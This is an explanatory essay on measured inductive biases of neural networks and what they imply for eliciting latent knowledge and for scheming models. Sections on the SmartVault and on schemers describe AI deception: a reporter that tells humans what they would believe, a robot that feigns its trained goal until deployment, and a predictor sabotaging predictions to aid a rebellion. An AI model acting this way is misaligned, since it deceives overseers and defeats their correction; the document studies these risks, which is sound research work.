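# What measured inductive biases of neural networks imply for honest reporters and for scheming models

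## Two choices that training data leave open

The inductive bias of a learning system is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. Every learner needs one. A straight line fits ten points that lie roughly in a row, but so do endlessly many curves that swing between the points, and the data don't determine which is right. Inductive bias matters throughout machine learning because a learner with a suitable bias predicts new cases well. It also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because two of the failures that worry them involve pairs of models that behave identically on every training example and quite differently afterwards. In the first pair, one question-answering system reports what a model has worked out about the world, and the other reports what a human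 would believe about it. In the second, one well-behaved model pursues the goal its developers set, and the other behaves well for the sake of some other goal.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. For each training example, a formula called the loss measures how badly the network did. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, which is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD, a name used loosely for several variants) takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves them all a little, and repeats with the next batch.

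Many parameter settings can reach the same low loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that networks with equal loss can compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and can therefore behave differently off-distribution (on inputs unlike those used in training). It argues that ordinary testing gives no assurance against this.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

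*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that no human could operate them all properly, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will come next. Humans judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions that score best.

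People judge action sequences by their footage, and some sequences that end with a fake on the pedestal or a tampered camera look just as good as those that keep the diamond safe. Yet the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless its internal computation represented the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such facts out of the predictor eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

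An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra output module (or head) trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. Nobody can label the hard cases reliably, so the developers would train the reporter on easy ones. They might let a weak AI operate the vault, whose attempts at tampering would be clumsy enough for people watching to see. Those people answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and SGD adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers hope it will keep answering correctly when the cases get harder.

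To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. The variables need not correspond. The predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is at that point, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Two reporters are then possible:

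- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms and says it. In the example it runs through the points in space, finds the diamond, and gives the human category that the location falls under.
- The **human simulator** works out what a human would believe on seeing the observations and says that. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and then repeats the inference that a human viewer would make.

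If a robber carries the diamond out in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the robber instead swaps it for a perfect-looking fake, the translator locates the real diamond outside the room and answers that it is gone, whereas the simulator relies only on the footage, which looks normal, and answers that the diamond is still there. Such cases are deliberately left out of the training set because people could not have labelled them. On the remaining cases, the two reporters give the same answers and have exactly the same loss, as long as every human label is correct. A mistaken label would favour the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. If SGD happens to find the simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool the camera.

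Christiano and colleagues grant that a real predictor will be messier than a Bayes net. They look for the worst case, so they count a training strategy as a failure if they can describe any coherent situation in which it produces the wrong reporter. The SmartVault example therefore shows that training could produce the human simulator, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find.

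### Schemers and aligned models

A schemer is a model that performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal it holds. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word a little more narrowly, for models that aim at reward in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Much of the literature calls this deceptive alignment. An aligned model, in the restricted sense used here, performs well in training because it pursues the goal the training specified. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the aligned model's goal is to collect gold coins. Carlsmith calls this a "training saint" but adds that it can still be dangerous, since developers may specify a bad goal.

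Carlsmith illustrates this ambiguity with a toy case reprinted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train a robot to go to location A, but the robot's own long-term goal is to reach location B. The developers adjust its parameters after each of two training episodes, then keep them fixed for three deployment episodes. If the robot heads for B immediately, it gets there once before the adjustment makes it go to A instead. If it understands its situation, it goes to A in both training episodes, keeps its goal intact, and then goes to B in all three deployment episodes. Its behavior in training is the same as that of a robot whose goal really is A.

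In Carlsmith's account, a scheming model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards, care about consequences beyond the current episode, and expect good performance now to help bring about the consequences it wants later. Mark Xu, one of the three authors of the ELK report, gave a shorter version in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He imagined an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder, and finds that the answer is always no during training but one day becomes yes after deployment. A check that always gives the same result during training does not affect the model's behaviour on the training set, although it may take up time or capacity that the network could have used for the task.

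Schemers and aligned models are not the only kinds of model that can score well in training. Carlsmith describes two others: one that values reward within the episode for its own sake, and one that has picked up a goal close to the intended one without any strategy behind it, such as collecting gold things in general when coins were the only gold things in training. So knowing the relative odds of a schemer and an aligned model would not give the probability of either, since both might be rare compared with these other kinds.

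### The common form of the two questions

Christiano and colleagues drew the parallel between the two questions in the report that introduced the SmartVault. They wrote that techniques able to solve ELK would probably apply directly to deceptive alignment, because both problems "require finding regularizers that prefer an 'honest' policy" over another policy with the same loss. A regulariser is in effect an inductive bias that developers add on purpose. It is a penalty added to the loss for something other than wrong answers, such as the complexity of a computation or the time it takes. When two solutions answer every training question equally well, training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

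*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises what the two problems share. It considers two goals for which the same behaviour is optimal throughout training, but which call for very different behaviour elsewhere. A lemma in the paper shows that if a training method may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal on new ones. The paper derives an impossibility theorem for ELK from the same reasoning. The lemma concerns goals in general, so it can also apply to a schemer's goal. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the method may output any such agent, which means the method has no inductive bias to separate them. Real training does have biases, and the lemma does not establish which goal they favour.

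The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has kept treating the problems together. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, described both as cases where a model produces a good-looking output for an abnormal reason. A diamond normally appears on camera because it is in the room, but after a heist it appears because the robber has built a convincing copy. A video predictor whose real goal is more paperclips might predict accurately in training because its survival depends on it, then give deliberately wrong predictions once deployed to help a robot rebellion. A method that could tell when the usual explanation for an output has stopped applying might catch both. *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, from October 2024, still listed ELK as one of ARC's two central subproblems. The other was keeping models aligned on unfamiliar inputs, where scheming is the standard example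 of failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by one of its researchers, reports that nobody has turned the idea of such a method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that work on it has mostly been given low priority.

Until such a remedy exists, much depends on what ordinary training tends to produce by default. The answer may differ between the two problems, even though they have the same form. The reporters are two ways of reading a predictor that already exists, while the schemer and the aligned model pursue different goals. A bias that favors the direct translator therefore might not favor the aligned model, and might even favor the schemer.

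### Keeping account of the odds

Several different things could tip either choice, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to keep them apart. An exact Bayesian learner starts from a prior, the probability it gives to each solution before it sees the data, and arrives at a posterior, the probability it gives afterwards. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the rule, the posterior weight of a theory is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability the theory gave to the data that actually came up. If the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, then the total training loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the multiplication turns into a sum. For two classes of solution, A and B, with the same loss throughout each class:

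log-odds of A over B = (total loss of B − total loss of A) + log (prior mass of A ÷ prior mass of B)

When the two losses are equal, the first bracket is zero, so the odds after training are the same as the odds before it, and more data of the same kind will never change them.

The logarithms are measured in bits or nats. A bit is a factor of two in the odds and a nat is a factor of about 2.718, so one bit is about 0.693 nats. Carlsmith illustrates the bit with a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. If half of them are men, establishing that the murderer is a man takes one bit of evidence, because it halves the possibilities. He also warns against calling a hypothesis "simple" merely because it has a high prior. Occam's razor is a real claim only if simplicity is defined independently of the prior, such as by the length of a program or the number of parameters that a computation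 uses. Whether a given learner favours what is simple in that sense is then a factual question.

Suppose that a learner favours short descriptions, with each additional bit of length halving a solution's prior probability. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the shorter is then exponentially more probable, as Bengio and colleagues note. The prior of a class of solutions is the sum of its members' priors, so a class with longer descriptions can make up the difference by having more members. For example, if class A has one member and class B has 1,024 members, each with a description ten bits longer, the two classes have equal priors. The counting argument, which holds that scheming is likely because so many different goals lead to it, relies on a sum of this kind. But each goal adds only its own prior to the sum, so a large number of very improbable goals may still add up to little.

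Variants within a class may also differ in how well they fit the data. Each variant then contributes its prior multiplied by the exponential of minus its total loss, and the odds are the ratio of the two classes' sums. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write this for neural networks as an integral over a region of parameter space, where the prior corresponds to the random distribution from which training draws its starting parameters. One of their examples compares a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one.

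Suppose, for example, that solution A has a prior advantage of 20 bits (about 13.9 nats) over solution B. The prior then favors A by about a million to one (2^20). With a million training examples, B makes up this gap if its average loss is 0.000014 nats per example lower than A's. That is the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 and giving it 0.89999. A single example could also close the gap, if B is nearly certain of the right answer and A gives it a probability of one in a million.

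So a difference in fit too small for a developer to notice on a loss curve can outweigh a very large prior advantage. Carlsmith makes a similar point with larger numbers. Even if there were 2 to the power 100 schemer-like goals for every other kind, he argues, SGD might supply the 100 bits of selection needed to overcome that ratio in a hundred extra updates, if each at least halves the remaining options. Spread over a million examples, 100 bits is about 0.00007 nats per example. All of this assumes that something in training distinguishes the two solutions. If their losses are exactly equal, as with the two reporters under perfect labels, there is no selection between them and the prior alone determines the outcome.

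The formula assumes that the loss is a log-probability, which suits a network that predicts text or answers questions. Accounts of scheming usually involve reinforcement learning, where a model acts and receives rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the Bayesian treatment to that setting, replacing loss with regret (how far a policy's reward falls short of the best attainable). Here too, a Bayesian learner may, depending on how much experience it has had, prefer a simpler policy with more regret to a complex policy with less.

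As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out, real training is not exact Bayesian inference, and SGD need not find the parameters that the posterior makes most probable. The accounts therefore need a third entry for the route that SGD takes. SGD changes a network in small steps from its current state, so what the network learns early can shape what it learns later. Carlsmith raises the possibility that a model that reaches a schemer-like goal early enough could be locked into it, even if SGD would favor another sort of model overall. He also suspects that a slight drop in performance could get lost in the noise of training, in which case a difference of 0.000014 nats might matter much less in SGD than in Bayesian inference. The third entry is whatever the other two fail to explain. It could be negligible or outweigh them both, and only comparisons with trained networks can show which. The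 prior is easier to study, because a researcher can sample it by drawing a network's parameters at random, as at the start of training, and checking what function the network computes.

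## Random networks tend to compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a very small network. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives one output, also 0 or 1. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one for each combination's output, fully describes the function the network computes. There are 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38. The network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons each. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the results and another parameter called a threshold term, and applies the ReLU activation function to the sum. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers checked that this network can express almost all of the 2^128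 functions.

The researchers drew every weight and threshold at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs, and recorded the resulting string of outputs. They repeated this with fresh parameters 10^7 times for most of the distributions they tried and 10^10 times for one. The parameter-function map takes each parameter setting to the function the network computes, and the share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

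If all functions were equally likely, even 10^10 draws would almost certainly never give the same string twice. In fact some strings came up again and again. Ranked from most to least frequent, they closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

P(r) = 1 ÷ (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 ÷ (88.7 r)

This formula has no adjustable parameters. It predicts that the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws, compared with a fraction of 3 × 10^-39 if all functions were equally likely. It also predicts that each doubling of rank adds the same share, 1/128 of all draws, so half the draws should land among the 2^64 most common functions, which are only one in 2 × 10^19 of all functions. But most of this is extrapolation, because a sample of 10^10 draws cannot resolve probabilities much below 10^-10. The estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude assumes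 that the law holds for functions far too rare to sample.

To test whether the common functions were also simple, the team needed a measure of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, can't be computed, so they used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. This method cuts a string into words and adds a word to its dictionary whenever a new pattern appears, so a repetitive string needs few words. For a 128-bit string, the complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128). A string of all 0s or all 1s scores 7.

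In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The team dropped functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance gives an estimated probability of 10^-8 however rare the function is. Other complexity measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping one bit changes the output.

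### Why a common function must be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern from a general bound on input-output maps:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each additional unit of complexity divides the upper bound on P(f) by 2^a.

The bound comes from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. According to the theorem, a universal computer that reads random bits as its program prints a string x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The probability is at least 2^(−K(x)) because that is the chance that random bits spell out this shortest program. The theorem also rules out strings that are common but complex. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) gives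 the intuition that a string with many long descriptions must also have a short one.

That second half carries over to neural networks. Suppose a function f comes up in one draw out of every thousand. Anyone who knows the architecture and the sampling distribution could, in principle, work out the probability of every function and assign each a code word, with shorter words for commoner functions. A standard coding method gives f a word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, which here is 10. The word, together with a description of the architecture and the sampling rule, is enough to reconstruct f. Therefore

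K(f) ≤ log2(1 ÷ P(f)) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c is the length of the description of the network and the sampling rule. The constants a and b absorb c and the difference in scale between true Kolmogorov complexity and its computable substitute.

The inequality is only informative if c is small. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it is, because the length of a network's description grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the truth table doubles in length with each new input. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that an arbitrarily complex map could give any output any probability, which would break the link between probability and complexity.

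The first half of Levin's theorem does not carry over to random networks. A universal computer can run any program, but a random network can't, so a function with a short program has no guaranteed minimum probability. It may need finely tuned weights that random draws almost never produce. For example, parity, the function that answers 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes one line of code. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) shows that in a simplified network with discrete weights, the prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas in disjunctive normal form, a list of input patterns joined by "or". Parity on seven inputs needs 64 patterns, each specifying all seven inputs, so it should be very rare in that network. The bound is therefore only an upper limit, and many simple functions can have probabilities far below it. A typical random draw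 still gives a function whose probability is near the bound, because functions far below it rarely come up. Whether "simple" in these experiments means having a short program is a question for later.

A network with no bias would also satisfy the bound. It would give every function a probability of 2^(−128), and the bound falls only to about that level, even for the most complex strings. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a map is biased, only what the bias must look like if there is one.

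### A proof for the perceptron

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the bias exists even in the simplest network, a perceptron. A perceptron has no hidden layers. It multiplies each of its n binary inputs by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it outputs 1. If the weights are random and their distribution is symmetric about zero along each axis, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

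The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. Suppose the perceptron takes two input bits and the first weight is larger in size than the second. If both weights are positive, the perceptron answers 1 to three of the four possible inputs (all except 00, where the sum is zero). If only the first is positive, it answers 1 to two inputs. If only the second is positive, it answers 1 to one input, and if neither is positive, it answers 1 to none. The four sign patterns are equally likely, so t is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Mingard and colleagues showed that the same pattern holds for any n and any set of weight sizes.

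A flat distribution over t is a strong bias, because far fewer functions have extreme values of t than middling ones. With seven inputs, only the all-zeros function has t = 0, so it gets a probability of 1/128. If all 2^128 truth tables were equally likely, its probability would be 2^(−128). The seven perceptron functions with t = 1 share another 1/128. For each value of t near 64, many functions share the same probability of 1/128.

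The theorem concerns entropy, which is lowest when all the answers are the same and highest when they split evenly. Entropy is a crude measure of complexity, since the string 010101... has maximum entropy despite its obvious pattern. Among functions with the same t, the team often found a further bias towards low Lempel-Ziv complexity, although its strength depended on the weight distribution. They also proved that for very wide networks the bias towards low entropy grows with each added ReLU layer.

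### Making the bias weaker

In these early experiments, researchers couldn't change the bias very much, so it was hard to show that the bias, and not some other property of networks, made trained networks generalise well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). They used tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1. When the initial weights are small, a random tanh network is in an ordered regime and gives similar inputs similar outputs. As the spread of the weights, σw, increases, the network enters a chaotic regime in which successive layers magnify small differences between inputs.

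They gave a 10-layer network the same seven binary inputs and drew its parameters 10^8 times at each of several values of σw from 1 to 8. At σw = 1 the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network. At σw = 8 the bias was weaker, and almost all the functions that came up were complex, even though the simplest functions were still, by their estimate, about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

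This happens because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any given complexity. This is roughly what happened at σw = 1. If P(f) falls even a little more slowly, complex functions get more of the total probability because there are so many of them. With P(f) proportional to 2^(−0.9K), for example, functions that are 100 bits more complex get about a thousand times as much probability in total, although each one is far less probable. At σw = 8, each of the simplest functions is 10^25 times as probable as the average of 3 × 10^-39, but that is still a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14. The counting argument for scheming depends on the same trade-off between the number of functions and the probability of each one.

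The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Since 2^64 functions fit any training set of this size, a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. For simple target functions, the networks with σw = 1 made far fewer test errors than those with σw = 8. The σw = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

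The prior also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. For a training set of m examples, the prediction was

P(K after training) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the probability that a random network has complexity K, and ε(K) is the error rate of the most accurate functions of that complexity. The second factor is the chance that such a function gets all m training examples right. With m = 64, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs has about a 61% chance of making no training errors, and one that is wrong on ten has about a 0.5% chance. Mingard and colleagues found that these predictions matched the results of 1,000 training runs per case well, across three targets and several training set sizes. Large initial weights might harm training in other ways too, but the predictions for σw = 8 and σw = 1 differ only in P(K), and they captured most of the difference in results.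 The next section covers a harder test, which is how closely SGD follows the prior for individual functions.

On two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), tanh networks also generalised worse as σw or the number of layers grew. The researchers estimated a prior over complexity for 1,000 MNIST images, and larger weights again shifted it towards complex functions. They could not calculate the likelihoods for systems this large, so the results resemble the Boolean case, but the researchers could not make the same kind of prediction.

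In a thesis from later the same year, Mingard reports that the priors of many architectures follow Zipf's law and argues that efficient learning requires this. A prior that falls more slowly with rank guarantees some generalisation error, while one that falls faster cannot fit many functions a learner might need.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives this result less weight, pointing out that any predictor has a simplicity bias of some kind, because any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. Finding that networks favour what one compression algorithm counts as simple can therefore "only be a starting point" for explaining why they generalise. The result isn't circular, since Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, but it doesn't explain why the regularities this algorithm detects should be the ones that matter in real data.

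### Activation functions and architecture

The insensitivity of ReLU networks to weight size is unusual. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) sampled random networks with two continuous inputs and drew each one's output over a grid of points as a greyscale image. They measured complexity in several ways, including how much fine ripple the image contained (its average Fourier frequency) and how well its values compressed. Almost every ReLU network produced a smooth, simple image, whatever its depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size.

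Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased complexity. The number of neurons per layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. The simplicity bias therefore comes from components that engineers happen to use, and a different set could favour a different level of complexity.

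The same biases appeared after training. In one experiment, each image showed a digit and a coloured band, both of which predicted the training label. Networks that computed the simplest functions with random weights learned to rely on the colour, which is the easier rule. Networks with a somewhat stronger bias towards complexity learned more about the digit, but when that bias was too strong, they got worse at the digit too. In another, a ReLU network reached perfect training accuracy on rapidly alternating patterns in modular arithmetic but failed on new cases. Some networks with other activations generalised when suitably scaled.

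In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) then used an outer training loop to design the activation function. The loop started from either ReLU or a flat line and optimised performance on held-out data over many training runs. For image classification, the search that began at ReLU ended close to GELU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved. For predicting numerical values, tables of mixed data and some algorithmic tasks, the search found irregular functions that favoured more complex solutions and generalised better. On one image dataset, networks with ReLU and with learned activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so a single complexity score leaves out part of what an architecture favours.

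Modern language models are transformers, which combine components that favor simple functions with others that favor complex ones. In 2024, Teney and colleagues gave the 2019 model GPT-2 random weights, prompted it with one random token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the 100 tokens it generated when it always chose the most probable next token. Averaged over 1,000 such sequences, the output was fairly compressible. Switching the activation function to ReLU made it simpler, and switching to tanh or sine made it more complex, much as in the smaller networks. This test is less direct than the Boolean experiment because it measures the complexity of only one output sequence per network, and a complicated function from prompts to continuations could still give a repetitive answer to a particular prompt.

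### What depth does

Depth can make the functions a random network computes simpler or more complex, depending on the activation function and the size of the weights. In the 2018 experiments, ReLU networks with five or eight hidden layers produced simpler functions than those with two. Tanh networks with large weights produce more complex functions as depth increases, and Mingard's thesis shows that in the limit of infinite depth, a chaotic tanh network gives every function the same probability.

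Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, worked out an exact answer for a system without weights. In his machine, every node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below. He illustrates it with moods. Your mood depends in some random way on Alice's and Bob's, and each of theirs depends in some random way on Carol's and Dan's. There are 16 possible ways for one mood to depend on two others, all equally likely at each step, but the overall dependence of your mood on Carol's and Dan's is far from uniform:

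| Overall function of two inputs | One random function | 1 layer added | 2 layers added | 3 layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 6.3% | 16.6% | 24.9% | 31.2% |
| True only if both inputs are | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| True if exactly one input is | 6.3% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

As layers are added, functions other than "always true" and "always false" become exponentially biased towards simplicity among themselves, with a slope that approaches the 2^(−K) of the ordered networks. More slowly, the two constant functions come to dominate, because once a layer loses the information about its inputs, no later layer can recover it. The critical depth, beyond which the constant functions dominate, grows as about 2^k for k inputs. A sequel, *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (2026), identifies the critical depth as the point at which the distribution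 is most biased.

Fink's measure of complexity depends only on how many entries in the truth table are 1, so it is close to the entropy of the perceptron theorem. By this measure, copying Carol's mood is exactly as complex as being happy when Carol's and Dan's moods differ, and the two are equally probable at every depth. The bias he derives is therefore towards lopsided functions. It doesn't explain why trained or random ReLU networks also favour regular patterns among functions whose answers are evenly split.

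### From 128 inputs to large networks

Direct counting works only when functions repeat within a feasible sample, which is why so many of these experiments use seven binary inputs. For larger problems, Valle Pérez and colleagues approximated the prior probability of a given set of labels by treating an infinitely wide random network as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. On ten MNIST images, the Gaussian process agreed closely with the frequencies from 10^7 draws of a real network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, labellings with higher estimated probability were again simpler, in the sense that fewer inputs were close to a change of answer.

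They also replaced a growing share of the correct training labels with random ones. As that share grew, the estimated prior probability of the labels fell by many orders of magnitude and the test error rose. They then used the prior to calculate upper limits on the expected error, assuming that training samples evenly from the solutions with no training error. For a convolutional network (a type designed for images) that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the limit was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%. The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets in the right order.

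Even these calculations cover only the labels that a network gives to a fixed list of images. A reporter that answers questions about a predictor, or a model with goals, computes a function over vastly more inputs, and random draws would never produce such a function. Any estimate of its prior probability has to rely on a measure of its complexity, and the measures in use have known limitations. The digits of π get a high Lempel-Ziv complexity score although a short program generates them, and a truth table's score depends on the order in which its inputs are listed. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks generalised better than chance on some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score when those functions came from random networks, but not on truly random functions. So the networks' own bias captures some regularities that the compression algorithm misses.

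## Whether training picks solutions in proportion to their volume

Developers train networks with SGD, which could favour solutions that drawing parameters at random would almost never produce. Under the volume hypothesis, training instead finds each low-loss solution roughly in proportion to its volume. A solution's volume is the share of parameter space, weighted by the initialisation distribution, that produces the same network behaviour. If the hypothesis is right, the prior of random networks carries over to trained ones, and the third entry in the accounts, for the route that SGD takes, is small.

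### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained and random networks function by function. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons classified MNIST digits as odd or even. They used a fixed training set S of 10,000 images and a test set of 100. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function f if they classified all 100 test images the same way. Under this definition, 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) functions fit S perfectly.

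P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training ends at f. They estimated it by training the network a million times and taking the share of runs that ended at f. Each run started from fresh random parameters and stopped after the first full pass through the data that left no training errors.

The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is the probability of getting f by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that label all of S correctly. For any function that fits S,

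P_B(f|S) = P(f) ÷ P(S)

where P(S), the combined prior of all the functions that fit, is the same for each of them. Random draws would practically never label 10,000 images correctly, so the team replaced the network with the Gaussian process that it approaches at infinite width. When the loss is the squared distance from a target of +1 or −1, a formula gives the posterior distribution of the outputs on the test images. The team drew a million samples from it, turned positive outputs into one label and the rest into the other, and counted functions as before. For the more usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) there is no exact formula, and they used an approximation.

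The two counts agreed closely. The average function that fits S has a posterior probability of about 10^-30, yet for the common functions P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Both samples contained 913 functions in common, which covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Functions this accurate are extremely rare among the 2^100 possible functions. More than half of them get between 47 and 53 test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong.

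Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), for a recurrent network that judged film reviews, and for a small dataset about the ionosphere. The match was looser with cross-entropy loss, and they thought this was probably due to the approximation. Changes in architecture affected both training and the posterior. Adding max-pooling, a standard component of image networks, to a convolutional network made the most accurate function they had found more probable in both.

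The optimiser's settings had smaller effects, which the team calls second-order. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, the average test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the step size) at batch size 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely matched those at batch size 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better instead. The choice of optimiser also mattered a little. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

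The accounts measure in bits, and a factor of ten is about 3.3 bits. In the main experiment, the route SGD took therefore usually changed a common function's log-probability by no more than about three bits. A change of that size might erase a prior advantage of two bits, but it would leave most of a 20-bit advantage intact.

The agreement also depended on the prior strongly favouring some functions over others. When the team randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD's average test error rose to 13.4% and the Gaussian process's to only 5.8%. The functions that appeared in both samples still covered 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of the training runs, so about three in four runs ended on a function that was absent from the posterior sample. Mingard and colleagues explain that forcing a network to fit random labels makes the posterior much flatter, so other influences can determine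 which function training finds. Volume may therefore be a poor predictor of which of two solutions training will pick when their volumes are close.

### Guess and Check

With a small enough training set, researchers can sample the posterior directly, without using the Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with a procedure called Guess and Check. It draws every parameter at random, tests whether the resulting network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't. Because the procedure uses no gradients, its chance of finding a solution depends only on that solution's volume.

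*Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes tests on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. A network of that size can get every training image right and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but the random networks that Guess and Check found to fit the training data had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Guess and Check is infeasible for larger training sets, so the team also tried Pattern Search, which changes one parameter at a time without using gradients. It generalised about as well as SGD, although they acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. In the earlier *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained one image network with 11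 gradient methods and two methods without gradients. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, which the team attributed mostly to the geometry of the loss.

Chiang and colleagues rescaled the networks' weights, sorted the networks into bins by loss, and compared Guess and Check with SGD only within each bin. They say SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have a relatively high loss even though they make no training errors.

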